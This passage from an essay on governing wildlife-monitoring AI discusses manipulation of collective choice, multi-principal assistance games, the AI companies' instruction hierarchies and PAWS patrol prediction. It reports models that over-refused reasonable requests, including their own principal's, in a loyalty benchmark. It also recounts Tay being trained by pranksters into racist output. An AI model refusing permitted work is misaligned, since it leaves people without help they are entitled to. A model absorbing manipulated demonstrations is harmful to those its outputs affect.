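When the scores are summed, the rhino area wins with 19. If the community reports 10 for the mixed plan instead of 7, that plan's total rises to 20 and it wins, giving the community a plan worth 7 to it instead of one worth 2. The funder can respond by reporting 0 for the mixed plan, which cuts its total to 13, so the rhino area wins again. The community has no useful reply, since even a 0 for the rhino area would leave that plan with 17 points against 15 for the farm edge. Anyone who uses these scores to plan the next season could conclude that the funder sees no value in the mixed plan, which it actually likes, and may drop the compromise.

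Giving each party a fixed total number of points helps only a little. The community's honest scores add up to 19, but it could keep to that total and still raise the mixed plan to 10 by taking two points from the rhino area and one from the farm edge.

Under the product rule, the funder can defeat the mixed plan with a smaller lie. The plan leads by 147 to 140, so reporting 6 instead of 7 is enough. Any party can defeat any plan by reporting 0, whatever the others think of it, so every party in effect has a veto.

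A community floor has a similar loophole if the community does its own scoring. If the community reported a score of 4 for the mixed plan, the farm edge would be the only eligible plan, and the floor would become a priority order. It would be better to set the floor as a quantity the other parties can count, such as eight patrol days a month along the fields.

Only the priority order gives nobody a reason to lie, and this pattern holds more generally. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that any rule for collective choice can be manipulated unless one party dictates the result or only two results are possible. Adding chance helps little, because the only random rules that resist manipulation are those that choose at random among rules of those two types.

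When a majority vote is restricted to two plans, each party does best by voting honestly, but the restriction shifts power to whoever chooses the two plans. In the example, the rhino area beats either rival by two votes to one, so the mixed plan wins only if someone has left the rhino area off the shortlist.

### Multi-principal assistance games

The same difficulty arises when software learns what people want by watching them instead of asking for scores. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a robot helps a person whose goals it must infer from their behaviour. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with different goals.

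In this setup, each of N people has a private reward function Rᵢ, a numerical measure of how much person i likes what happens, and demonstrates one course of action. The robot observes all the demonstrations, estimates the rewards and then tries to maximise W(R₁, …, Rₙ), where W is a rule for combining them, such as taking their sum or the smallest of them. Using the smallest would pick the mixed plan in the patrol example, because its lowest score is 3, compared with 2 for each of the others. With one person, the robot and the human have the same objective, so the human's best policy is to teach it well. With several, the robot maximises W while each person cares only about their own R, so a person may do better by teaching it something false.

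Demonstrations therefore work like votes, and Fickinger and colleagues showed that Gibbard's theorem applies to them. They also showed that a computer can quickly find the most advantageous dishonest demonstration for one widely used family of learning methods, which make the robot's behaviour match the average of the demonstrations. Suppose a patrol planner learned this way from a village that wants 60% of patrol time at the farm edge and a funder that wants 20%. Honest demonstrations would average 40%. If the village instead demonstrates patrols that never leave the farm edge, the average rises to 60%. The funder's best response is to demonstrate patrols that never go there, which brings the average to 50%, and neither demonstration then reflects what the village or the funder wants.

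A real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, a group of pranksters trained it to make racist remarks, partly by feeding it extreme examples.

The proposed remedy is a *collegial mechanism*, in which the demonstration itself has consequences for the person who gives it. Each person then maximises β × Rᵢ(own demonstration) + Rᵢ(what the robot does afterwards), where β measures how much the demonstration matters compared with the robot's later actions. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, and β is greater than M, each person always does best by demonstrating honestly. This is because a false demonstration lowers the first term by at least β and can raise the second by no more than M.

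In practice β will usually be smaller, but it can still discourage manipulation. Suppose a month of patrolling the mixed plan would lead the system to adopt it, while a month at the farm edge, the community's true favourite, would lead the system to choose the rhino area. By pretending to prefer the mixed plan, the community loses 3 points during the trial month and gains 5 afterwards. If the trial matters as much as what follows, the community is better off pretending. If the trial counts double, it loses 6 points and gains 5, so it does better to patrol as it really prefers. For a vote among three people over three options, Fickinger and colleagues calculated that the share of possible preferences open to manipulation fell from a third when the demonstration had no consequences to a ninth when β was 1.

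An earlier version, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), suggests arranging this by having people take turns operating a shared machine and live with the immediate results. The more turns they take, the more those results matter to them. A village system could let the community, the agency and the funder each direct real patrols for some weeks before anyone finalizes the settings.

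Demonstrations are a weak check on a foundation's honesty, because its programme officer doesn't walk the route. A village that demonstrates a false preference loses crops during the trial, whereas a funder abroad loses little beyond a worse quarterly report. Charging the funder for influence would not fix this. Fickinger and colleagues leave payments out of their model and note that willingness to pay is a poor guide to how much people care when their wealth differs. The evidence consists of proofs and small grid simulations, so it shows that demonstrations that penalise lying can reduce it in principle, but gives little indication of how a village and a ministry would behave.

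### Developers, account holders and users in language models

When people instruct a monitoring system through an assistant built on a general-purpose language model, the company that trained the model has already set an order of priority for instructions before the village writes its own.

OpenAI publishes its ranking of instructions in the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the ranking, called the "chain of command", fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them,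 and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

The chain has five levels. Root rules rank highest. They come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system messages come next, followed by developers' instructions and then users' instructions. Guidelines rank lowest and are weak defaults that context alone can override.

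OpenAI uses "developer" for whoever builds an application on its model and writes the standing instructions. On a wildlife platform, that could be the software company, the account holder or both. Suppose a foundation holds the account and writes, "Send every photo of a person in the northern block to the park command centre." A village monitor then asks the system to leave out photos of women collecting firewood. The foundation's instruction has developer authority and the monitor's has only user authority, so if the model follows OpenAI's chain of command, it sends the photos to the command centre. Land ownership affects the outcome only if someone has written it into the standing instructions. The women in the photos rank below everyone else because they haven't given the system any instructions.

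This design makes some sense because an account holder has accepted the company's terms and can lose access for breaking them, while the person typing could be anyone who picked up the phone. Without such an order, a poacher with a stolen handset could learn where tonight's patrol is going. But the order gives priority to whoever signs the contract, and in many projects that is the funder.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar but looser ranking, with Anthropic first, then "operators" who build products on the model, then users. An operator may narrow what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against their basic interests, for example by having it collect their data illegally. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider people other than these three principals. Under those rules, a village monitor who uses the assistant has some protection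 against the foundation, but a herder in a photograph can rely only on the model's general consideration for others. Mowshowitz describes the broader difference as OpenAI's rules of action versus Anthropic's emphasis on character.

OpenAI's root rules could also help monitored people. According to Mowshowitz, the revision puts more weight at the root level on not exposing private personal information and not breaking applicable laws. That could block some requests from funders and village councils. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI says its working models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so it is unclear how reliably the rules would block such requests.

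Agency law offers a useful test of whether a village is really a principal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025) draws on the American legal definition, under which an agent acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A system that a foundation runs for a village's benefit may act on the village's behalf without being under its control. The definition also requires the agent's consent, so it applies to software only by analogy. The most direct remedy is for the village to hold the account. If it lacks the money or staff, the standing instructions should set out the community's reserved powers, and nobody should be able to change them without the community's approval. Telling the assistant that the village comes first does a monitor little good, because users can't give their own instructions higher priority.

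### How well models follow a long ranking

A village may want more levels than the built-in order provides. It might rank a court order above a council decision, the council above the foundation, and the foundation above a visiting researcher. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tested whether models can follow such rankings. They wrote 853 tasks with instructions tagged by priority, using up to 12 levels. About half were coding problems with conflicting style rules, and the rest came from 46 real-world AI agents. A model passed a task only if it obeyed every instruction that should have prevailed, and in the coding tasks its program also had to work.

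| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 31.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3% |

By contrast, OpenAI had reported over 99% for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with only two levels. Zhang and colleagues also found that models' accuracy fell by 7 to 24 percentage points between the easiest version of the coding tasks, with six levels and no conflicts, and the hardest, with twelve levels and up to 11 conflicts. When the researchers marked the same ranking with scores instead of ranks, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each lost about 8 points on the coding tasks.

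These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a village. The average coding task contained almost ten conflicts, and a single mistake meant failing the task, whereas a monitor's message might contain only one conflict. The human checks suggest that some tasks were flawed, so even a perfect model might score only about 80%. GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks also rose from 15.5% to 60.9% when it could reason at length, and all of these early-2026 models now have successors. Still, a system that sends thousands of alerts a year could do harm even with a small error rate, particularly if an error sends a neighbour's picture to a police officer.

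*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested whether 13 models stayed loyal to one principal while talking to another party who wanted something different, such as a buyer probing for a seller's lowest price. Nine models failed in under 20% of cases. Three failed in 53.6% to 75.3%, mostly by refusing reasonable requests, including their own principal's. Models that leaked less tended to refuse more, and neither a better prompt nor extra training eliminated this trade-off. A village assistant would face the same trade-off if strangers could message it, since it must warn farmers that elephants are coming without telling callers where the cameras are. However, the benchmark assumes a single rightful principal, while a village system usually has several.

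The safest course is to enforce the most important priorities outside the model. Ordinary access controls can prevent a foundation's account from receiving any photo taken on a footpath, however the model ranks the foundation's request. Zhang and colleagues make the related assumption that the surrounding software attaches the priority tags and end users can't.

### A model priority order for a village system

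The order below is a proposal, and nobody has tested it in the field. A higher row prevails over a lower one.

| Who decides | On what | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The law, as courts apply it | Rights of everyone recorded; court orders; duties to protect life | An official's request is not a court order |
| The community | Sensor sites; what triggers an alert; who receives it; any secondary use; renewal or removal | May not reduce anyone's legal rights |
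| Funder and community, by written agreement | Purposes of the grant; reports on spending | Gives no power over the community's matters |
| Users | Daily patrols; whether and how to respond to an alert | Must respect agreed floors |
| Developer | Default settings | Any row above may change them |

The law comes first because a village can't opt out of it and because it may protect people from the village. The hard cases, where a state uses its legal powers to take over the system or demand its data, need separate safeguards.

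In the patrol example, the community would use its reserved powers to set the minimum of eight days a month along the fields. The parties could then add up their scores for the plans that meet this minimum, which leads to the mixed plan. If no plan met it, the existing patrols would continue until the parties drew up a new plan.

Stopping the system needs a different rule from steering it. A camera that is wrongly off for a day usually does less damage than one that wrongly sends a family's pictures to the police, so more people should be able to stop it than to direct it:

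- The community's chosen body may stop all or part of the system at any time, and so may a court with jurisdiction.
- A user may switch off a device or a location feed that is putting someone in danger, and has to report it the same day.
- A monitored person may have one camera paused for up to three days if it records a home, a washing place or a similarly private spot.
- The developer may stop the software to fix a security fault.
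- The funder may stop paying after agreed notice, but may not take the data with it or redirect the alerts.

Only the community's body may restart anything that someone has stopped. If a monitored person asked for the pause, an arbiter must rule on the complaint before the three days end.

Someone could help a relative poach by having a camera paused that night. An individual's pause therefore covers a single device for a short time, and the system should log it. Rangers' distress signals should stay on during any pause, unless the ranger carrying the device turns them off.

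The shutdown mechanism should also work without the assistant's cooperation. KIberblick reports that OpenAI's revised Spec has a new section on human oversight, under which models should not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. But a model that generally complies with shutdown orders may still fail to identify a particular village elder as someone entitled to give one. A switch on the camera, or a password that cuts off its network access, works whether or not the model identifies the person using it.

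*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) offers a model for handling the disputes that remain. It sets out rules for AI agents that belong to different principals and have to work on the same thing, such as a shared program or a family's travel plans. Qian, Fang and Li reason that, without a common superior, the parties can settle a dispute only through mutual agreement, a policy fixed beforehand or an arbiter they have already accepted. In the stricter version of the protocol, each agent announces a change and waits for approval before making it. If a dispute outlasts a time limit, the software blocks further changes to the disputed part. A human can always step in, and the log records who decided what.

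A village can borrow the advance notice, the named arbiter and the log. The freeze needs adapting, because blocking changes favours whoever prefers the current setting. For example, in a dispute over a camera that photographs women at a stream, a freeze would leave the camera running. Any disputed function that records people should be off until someone settles the dispute.

The arbiter could be a panel of three. The community would name one member, the funder and the agency would together name another, and those two members would choose a chair from a different community. The parties should fund the panel at the start, so that no panellist depends on one side for a fee, and give it 14 days to decide. It could rule on settings and alerts, but it could not overrule a court or make the community accept new sensors.

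### Objections to putting the community first

A community could make a permanent mistake, such as insisting on guarding maize while poachers kill the last rhinos nearby. The proposed order partly addresses this by giving the community control of the sensors and a guaranteed share of the patrols, but leaving the other patrols open to bargaining. Funders make mistakes too, and they don't live with the crop losses or the armed patrols that follow. These points don't fully answer the rhino case, so the arbiter could order extra patrols at one named site for a few weeks, without new cameras, to prevent a permanent loss while the parties argue.

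More worryingly, the community may oppress some of its own members. A headman could use the alerts to see who visits his rival, or a majority could aim every camera at a minority's grazing land. Local surveillance can be worse than surveillance from a distant office, because the person looking at a photo recognises the people in it. Ranking a community above its funder shouldn't mean ranking its leaders above its members, so individuals need to be able to reach the arbiter and the courts without going through the headman. Suppliers can also refuse to take part. These protections will sometimes fail, for instance where the headman picks the community's panellist and the nearest court is a day's travel away. In a village like that, it is probably better to install nothing that records people, whoever would hold the account.

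Outsiders have rights as well. A herder who crosses the village's land twice a year has no vote in its council, but by the standard of Konya and colleagues, a local system should still be accountable to him because it affects him. He doesn't need an equal say over patrol days, but he does need a guaranteed way to see and correct what the cameras record about him and guaranteed access to the arbiter, in addition to the notice and hearing due to any neighbour. The table puts these protections in its top row where the law provides them. Where the law doesn't, the founding agreement should add them and bar the council from removing them on its own.

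People far away who want rhinos to survive also have a real claim, and funders often say they represent these people. But a foundation's board represents them weakly, since nobody elected it and its priorities may change with the next strategy. Wildlife law usually expresses the same interest with more authority, and it already ranks above the community in the proposed order. A funder that wants more protection than the law requires can offer the village something in return, and the village can refuse.

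## Choosing what the system predicts and where patrols go

Even when a community holds the account and chooses every camera site, patrols may still follow someone else's priorities. Software that helps plan patrols ranks places by whatever its developers trained it to predict. If they trained it on crop damage, it ranks field edges highest, but if they trained it on every kind of "illegal activity", the top places are those where people most often break any rule, which may just be the nearest place to cut firewood. Developers tend to make this choice early, while preparing the data, and it can settle much of what a village, a funder and a wildlife agency would otherwise negotiate.

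The best-documented example is PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, which predicts where poachers will strike and uses those predictions to plan ranger patrols. Computer scientists introduced it in 2014, and Milind Tambe's group, now at Harvard, has developed it with the Uganda Wildlife Authority and large conservation organisations.

### From patrol records to a risk map

*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observations that rangers enter in SMART. It divides a park into 1 km by 1 km cells and the year into three-month periods, which is roughly how often rangers make new patrol plans. Each cell has fixed features, such as slope, forest cover, animal density and the distance to rivers, roads, villages and patrol posts. The researchers also estimate *patrol effort*, measured here as the kilometres patrolled in each cell, by connecting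 the rangers' recorded positions. Rangers typically record a position only every 30 minutes, so the route in between is partly a guess, and it is less accurate in Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary, where rangers ride motorbikes.

The model learns to predict whether rangers found signs of poaching, such as snares, firearms, cartridges or dead animals, in a cell during a given period. Rangers found signs in 14.3% of cases in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, but in only 0.36% (155 out of 43,269) in Srepok. The model also receives the previous period's patrol effort in the cell, because earlier patrols may have scared poachers off.

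A 1 is fairly reliable evidence that someone poached there, but it doesn't show when. As Save the Elephants' *PAWS anti-poaching AI predicts where illegal hunters will show up next* explains, rangers can't tell whether a snare is new or has been there for months. A 0 is much weaker evidence, because rangers may have walked past a well-hidden snare.

### When rangers walk further in one cell than in another

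Suppose two cells each have a 50% chance of holding snares in any season. If snares are present, the chance that rangers find them is 1 − e^(−0.1d), where d is the number of kilometres they walk there. Each extra kilometre adds less than the one before. *Detecting deterrence from patrol data* (Dobson, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2018) uses a curve of the same shape to simulate patrols.

| | Cell A | Cell B |
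|---|---|---|
| Distance walked | 10 km | 2 km |
| Chance of finding snares that are present | 63% | 18% |
| Chance that rangers record a find | 32% | 9% |

A model that treats the records as the truth will rate cell A about 3.5 times as risky as cell B, although the two are identical.

The harm from this depends on how managers use the ranking. If they divide the next season's 12 km in proportion to the recorded rates, A gets 9.3 km and B gets 2.7 km. The season after that, the split is 8.7 and 3.3. Extra walking in A brings diminishing returns, so the gap slowly closes. But if managers send everyone to the top-ranked cell, B produces no records, and a model that treats a lack of finds as a lack of snares will keep rating B as safe. People who use cell A then meet every patrol, although their land has no more snares than their neighbours'.

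This also wastes patrols. If rangers walked 6 km in each cell, they would make finds in an average of 0.45 cells per season, compared with 0.35 if they walked all 12 km in A.

If the detection curve is known, dividing the recorded rate by the chance of finding what is there gives the true risk. For A this is 32% divided by 63%, and for B it is 9% divided by 18%, so both come to about 50%. But nobody knows the curve exactly. If B is dense forest, where the true coefficient is 0.05 instead of 0.1, rangers will record finds only about 5% of the time. Dividing by 18% then gives 26%, about half the true risk.

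PAWS handles this by giving more weight to blank records from longer patrols. In the example, finding no snares after 10 km should lower the estimated chance of snares from 50% to 27%, while finding none after 2 km should lower it only to 45%. Xu and colleagues therefore train 10 to 20 models, each with a different minimum patrol effort. For each model, they discard blank records from cells below the minimum but keep every record of a find. They then combine the models, using the weights that best predict records held back from training.

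This method raised the models' AUC by 0.100 on average. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen cell with a find above a randomly chosen cell without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Murchison, one version's AUC rose from 0.633 to 0.697, which is useful but still leaves many cells in the wrong order.

The finished map gives the chance that rangers will find poaching at a stated level of patrol effort. Managers need to compare cells at the same level of effort. With 5 km of patrol in each cell, a correct map would show 20% for both cells A and B.

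A newer model separates poaching from detection explicitly. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Against Poaching*, give each cell a probability r that poaching occurs in a month, and each visit j a probability pⱼ that rangers detect it if it does. With two visits, the chance of finding nothing is

(1 − r) + r(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The first term covers months with no poaching and the second covers months when rangers missed it. Training adjusts r and p to make the actual records as likely as possible. Repeat visits help because when one visit to a cell finds poaching and another that month finds none, the blank is evidence of poor detection rather than of no poaching.

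Removing the detection part cut the model's average score in Murchison from 0.41 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The full model beat the best alternative by 7.0% there and by 10.2% in Queen Elizabeth National Park. The tests used old records from areas with many past finds, and Kong and colleagues had to score the predictions against what rangers found, since nobody knows what rangers missed. The model's advantage over a simple linear model was largest near patrol posts and beside heavily patrolled cells, so it helps least in rarely patrolled areas, where the bias is worst.

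### The patrol game and the route planner

If a park sent every patrol to the highest-risk cells on its map, poachers would notice. PAWS therefore borrows from *security games*, which model a contest between a defender with few patrols and an attacker who watches them. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) traces the approach to Los Angeles airport, where a system introduced in 2007 randomised police patrols of the terminals.

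In the standard version, the defender first commits to a probability of guarding each target. The attacker knows these probabilities, but not where the patrol will be today, and picks the target with the highest expected gain. Suppose one ranger team guards two cells. A poacher gains 4 from an unguarded cell A, 2 from an unguarded cell B and nothing from a guarded one. If the team is in A with probability c and otherwise in B, the poacher expects 4(1 − c) from A and 2c from B. The team does best by making these equal, which means guarding A with probability 2/3 each day. The poacher then expects about 1.33 from either cell. If the team always guarded A, the poacher would go to B and gain 2.

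Real poachers don't calculate this precisely, so PAWS learns from past records how they respond to patrols. Its model has a potential poacher in every cell, and rangers score 1 for each attack they detect. The software adds up, over all cells,

Pr(rangers find snares, if set) × Pr(poachers set them),

and looks for the patrols that make the total as large as possible.

That score favours some parties' aims over others'. It counts every detected attack equally, so a snare that might catch a small antelope adds as much as one on an elephant trail. A patrol that persuades someone not to set a snare scores nothing because there is no snare to find. The score suits a funder that reports how many snares were removed, but it gives no weight to a village's lost maize or to how often residents meet armed rangers.

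The planner also requires each patrol to start and end at a patrol post, have a fixed length and spend at least a minimum time in every cell it crosses. Xu and colleagues then reduce the value of cells where the prediction is uncertain. If g is the predicted chance of a find and ν is the uncertainty, scaled from 0 to 1, a cell's value is g − βgν, where β sets how much uncertainty lowers the value. With β at 1, a cell with a 30% chance of a find has a value of 0.27 if the uncertainty is 0.1 and 0.15 if it is 0.5.

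This caution makes sense for rangers who don't want to waste a day, but it steers patrols away from the places with the fewest records. In Murchison that was the south-east, which has few patrol posts and few large mammals. Xu and colleagues point out that a park could instead patrol uncertain cells to learn about them. They also say that accounting for uncertainty increases detection of snares by an average of 30%. They got that figure by scoring two sets of planned routes with the model's own formula, including its penalty, and rangers never walked the routes to check it.

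Rangers didn't want exact routes. According to Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020), the PAWS team learned that rangers rarely keep to one path and follow clues such as trampled grass. On long patrols they also needed campsites with running water, so the team added these to the planner. More recent work still aims to make patrols hard to predict. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) generates many plausible poaching scenarios and randomises patrols against them.

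### Field tests in Uganda and Cambodia

In the first test, in Queen Elizabeth National Park, rangers spent a month in two rarely patrolled areas that the model had flagged. They found three sets of snares, more than in 91% of past months, according to Perrault and colleagues. The test had no control group. In a longer test, rangers went to 27 areas with either high or low predicted risk. Kong and colleagues say this test lasted five months, while Perrault and colleagues say eight. Rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk ones, though few of the 27 areas were high-risk.

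Xu and colleagues then ran larger tests with three risk groups. In Murchison, they chose 2 km by 2 km blocks that rangers had seldom patrolled. In Srepok, they used 3 km by 3 km blocks, left out the more heavily patrolled half of the park, and picked five blocks for each risk group. The rangers in both parks did not know which blocks the model predicted to be risky. The last column below shows the number of cells with finds divided by the distance patrolled.

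| Test | Predicted risk | Cells with finds | Km patrolled | Cells with finds per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison, Nov–Dec 2017 | High | 6 of 18 (33%) | 71.6 | 8.4 |
| | Medium | 5 of 21 (24%) | 31.9 | 15.7 |
| | Low | 2 of 10 (20%) | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Murchison, Jan–Mar 2018 | High | 17 of 36 (47%) | 197.4 | 8.6 |
| | Medium | 7 of 34 (21%) | 83.4 | 8.4 |
| | Low | 1 of 13 (8%) | 45.1 | 2.2 |
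| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | High | 14 of 42 (33%) | 103.8 | 13.5 |
| | Medium | 5 of 40 (13%) | 111.4 | 4.5 |
| | Low | 0 of 36 | 84.1 | 0 |

The model ranked the groups correctly every time by the share of cells with finds, and the differences were statistically significant in both parks. But the Murchison rangers also patrolled the high-risk cells more intensively. In the first trial they covered about 4 km in each high-risk cell and 1.3 km in each low-risk one, so the test was affected by the same patrol-effort bias the model was designed to correct. The high-risk group had the fewest cells with finds per kilometre patrolled in that trial. This measure understates the model's performance because a cell counts only once however long rangers search it, but the share of cells with finds overstates it. Xu and colleagues take the extra effort as a sign that the rangers' instincts agreed with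 the model. That may be true, but it also suggests the rangers might have found these places without the model.

The Srepok results are more convincing because patrol effort was similar across the risk groups. In a second trial there, in February and March 2019, patrols made finds in 7 of 22 high-risk cells, 2 of 25 medium-risk cells and no low-risk cells.

Srepok's rangers also removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with the usual 200 or 300. The prediction model may explain only part of the increase, because Xu and colleagues warn against comparing a test month with past averages, and Srepok had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016. Removing the snares was still worthwhile, whether or not it deterred anyone, because each one could have killed an animal.

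These tests show that the model can direct rangers to places where they find more snares, at least in parks with years of patrol records. They don't show that it beats experienced rangers, because there was no comparison group of rangers who chose where to patrol themselves. The tests also covered only the predictions, without the route planner.

### What parks have deployed and measured since

In 2019 Xu and colleagues expected SMART to include PAWS within about a year, which would have made it available to more than 800 protected areas. In late 2020 Mongabay reported that the next version of SMART would include the risk maps, but that the route planner wasn't ready. An undated post by SMART's programme manager describes a beta version of PAWS released for testing with SMART 7, and a visit to the Rio Bravo reserve in Belize. Rangers there went to some of the predicted hotspots and recorded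 hunting bait and illegal logging. They already knew some of these places well. The post gives no figures, and no published study appears to have measured how poaching changed in parks that used the SMART version.

Kong and colleagues planned to pilot their newer model in Murchison and in Nigeria's Cross River National Park, and to integrate it with SMART only if the pilots went well. They intended to measure snares found per kilometre and whether patrols found more in cells rated riskier, which are again measures of detection. ATTA's *Open-source tools drive anti-poaching gains in Africa* (2025) credits SMART and EarthRanger with helping teams in Zambia's Kafue National Park make 322 apprehensions in 2021, but the park was using them to coordinate patrols and analyse data, not to test predictions.

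More detections can't show that poaching fell. Rangers may find more snares per kilometre because they search better places or because there are more snares, and fewer because poachers stayed home or hid their snares better. Dobson and colleagues simulated patrols with and without a deterrent effect and found that the usual graph, which plots finds per unit of effort against effort, gave wrong answers about deterrence. Plotting the change in finds per unit of effort against the change in effort worked much better, provided they knew roughly how long poachers took to react.

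An independent measure is safer still. *Boots on the ground* (Astaras, Linder and colleagues, 2020) used 12 acoustic sensors to count gunshots in Cameroon's Korup National Park before and after the park stepped up its patrols. AI did not plan the patrols, so this is evidence about enforcement in general. Between November and February, rangers covered 971 km, up from 175 km and 133 km in the same months of the previous two years. Judged by distance alone, the patrols would have looked like a great success, but the sensors picked up 766 gunshots, 15% and 21% more than in those years. Gunshots fell sharply in January and February, which may reflect a delayed effect, but patrol effort didn't predict gunshots once the researchers had accounted for rain and moonlight.

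The wider evidence on whether patrols work is also thin. Rytwinski, Pickles and colleagues (2026), in *The evidence base for ranger patrol effectiveness in conservation*, started with 57 studies and could use only 15. Wildlife was somewhat more abundant where or when patrols operated, but the studies were too weak to establish that patrols were the cause. Randomised trials could test this more reliably.

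Effects on residents are an even larger gap. Xu and colleagues count snares, cells and kilometres, but they don't report how many people rangers stopped or searched, how many of those people had done nothing wrong, or whether herders gave up grazing land to avoid patrols. A village that wants this information has to ask someone to record it from the start, because SMART's patrol logs reflect the ranger's point of view.

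### What counts as illegal activity

The label in PAWS depends on what rangers recorded and which of those records the researchers counted as poaching. A wire snare is labelled 1 whether the person who set it was feeding a family or supplying a trader. PAWS contains no information about motives, and rangers who find a snare with nobody near it have none either.

Broader labels are riskier for residents. Suppose rangers find something illegal beside a river in eight seasons out of ten, but in seven of those they find only cut firewood. On a ridge, they find only wire snares, in four seasons out of ten. A model trained on all illegal activity will rate the river at 80% and the ridge at 40%, so patrols will go to the river, where they will mostly find women with firewood. A model trained on the same records to predict only snares will rate the river at 10% and the ridge at 40%, so patrols will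 go to the ridge.

Real patrol records contain a similar mix of offences. *Spatiotemporal trends of illegal activities from ranger-collected data* (Critchlow, Plumptre and Driciru, 2015) analyses each type of offence separately, using patrol data from the area around Queen Elizabeth National Park for 1999 to 2012. The most common were encroachment, for example by herders with cattle, and non-commercial poaching, such as snaring for meat. Different offences happened in different places. A map of all the offences combined would mostly have shown where poor people graze animals and catch food, and little about where ivory poachers operate.

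Some of what rangers record may not be an offence. A campsite could belong to poachers or to people gathering honey with a permit, and a camera that flags every person can't tell them apart. If those flags become training labels, lawful gathering raises a cell's risk score and brings more patrols, which then record more gatherers.

Separate labels are technically easy. According to SMART's post, PAWS can limit its predictions to one activity, such as logging, or to one season. In *Improving Law Enforcement Effectiveness and Efficiency in Protected Areas* (Critchlow, Plumptre and Andira, 2016), researchers planned patrols in Queen Elizabeth for different combinations of conservation priorities. Detections of some illegal activities rose by more than 250% with the same ranger resources. The best patrol plan therefore depends on which offences are given priority, and in most parks the residents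 don't decide that.

Narrow labels leave fewer examples of each offence. Srepok had 155 positive labels in six years, and splitting them into four offences would leave too few of each to learn much from. A small community forest will have fewer still. Where the data can't support separate models, a weak model of one serious offence is better than an accurate model of all offences pooled together, because an accurate map of firewood collection is of little use except to people who want to stop it. Dobson and colleagues also advise against pooling on statistical grounds, because the traces of different offences last for different lengths of time.

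### Places and persons

Police forces have faced these problems in towns. In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, Brantingham describes predictive policing as collecting data, forecasting crime from it and using the forecasts to decide what officers do. CREST's *Bad data worse predictions* warns that errors in crime records can lead to disproportionate policing of communities that police already watch too closely.

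Conservation is worse off than policing in one respect, because patrols shape its records more completely. Dobson and colleagues point out that wildlife crimes come to light only when patrols find them, whereas a burglary victim can call the police from a street that officers never visit. However, PAWS measures patrol effort and tries to correct for it. Policing forecasts have also had stricter tests. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) ran randomised trials in Los Angeles and Kent that compared forecasts with hotspot maps made by professional crime analysts. The PAWS tests included no such comparison with existing practice.

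Defenders of place-based systems reply that these models predict risk for places, not people. This is a real advantage. PAWS doesn't use names, faces or criminal records, and nobody gets a personal risk score that follows them to the next village. In the middle of a large park, where almost nobody has a lawful reason to be, a high-risk cell may only mean that rangers search more carefully for wire snares.

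The reply is weaker near homes, because a square kilometre at the edge of a village may contain two families' fields, and a prediction about the place is then in practice a prediction about them. The model uses distance to villages as a feature, so if past patrols found more poaching near one village, it can learn to associate living nearby with risk. Rangers may also behave differently once they know the score. They didn't know it in the field tests, but a ranger who enters a square marked red on a map expects to find a poacher and may treat a man with a machete as one.

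### Limits a community can set

Under an agreement that reserves control of alert settings and a minimum share of patrols for the community, its council could also approve what the system predicts. The council should see a list, in the local language, of every activity the system would be trained to predict, and strike out the lawful ones. It could keep subsistence hunting as a separate label for research, such as learning whether hunters are running short of game, without letting that label influence patrols.

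Some places, such as homes, shrines, washing places and the paths women use to collect firewood, can be off limits to patrols based on predictions. The planner can do this by fixing patrol effort in those cells at zero. Deleting the cells' records isn't enough, because the model would still estimate their risk from their features. The zones should be small, or poachers will learn to use them. Rangers could still enter to answer a call for help or a specific report.

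A cap on repeat patrols may reduce detection less than managers fear. With the detection curve used above, cutting patrols in cell A from 10 km to 6 km lowers the chance of finding a snare that is present from 63% to 45%. Moving those 4 km to cell B raises the chance there from 18% to 45%. The cap protects A's residents from constant checks and improves overall detection, but the overall improvement occurs only because the two cells are equally risky. If one cell is much riskier, a cap leaves more snares in the ground, and the community should know that when it sets the cap.

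The park should also send some patrols, perhaps one in five, to permitted cells chosen at random instead of by the model. Critchlow and colleagues recommend regular patrols even where past offences are rare, because patterns change. Random selection also gives the model records from places that patrols would otherwise neglect. These patrols need not be armed, since village monitors looking for snares can collect the same data with less risk of a confrontation.

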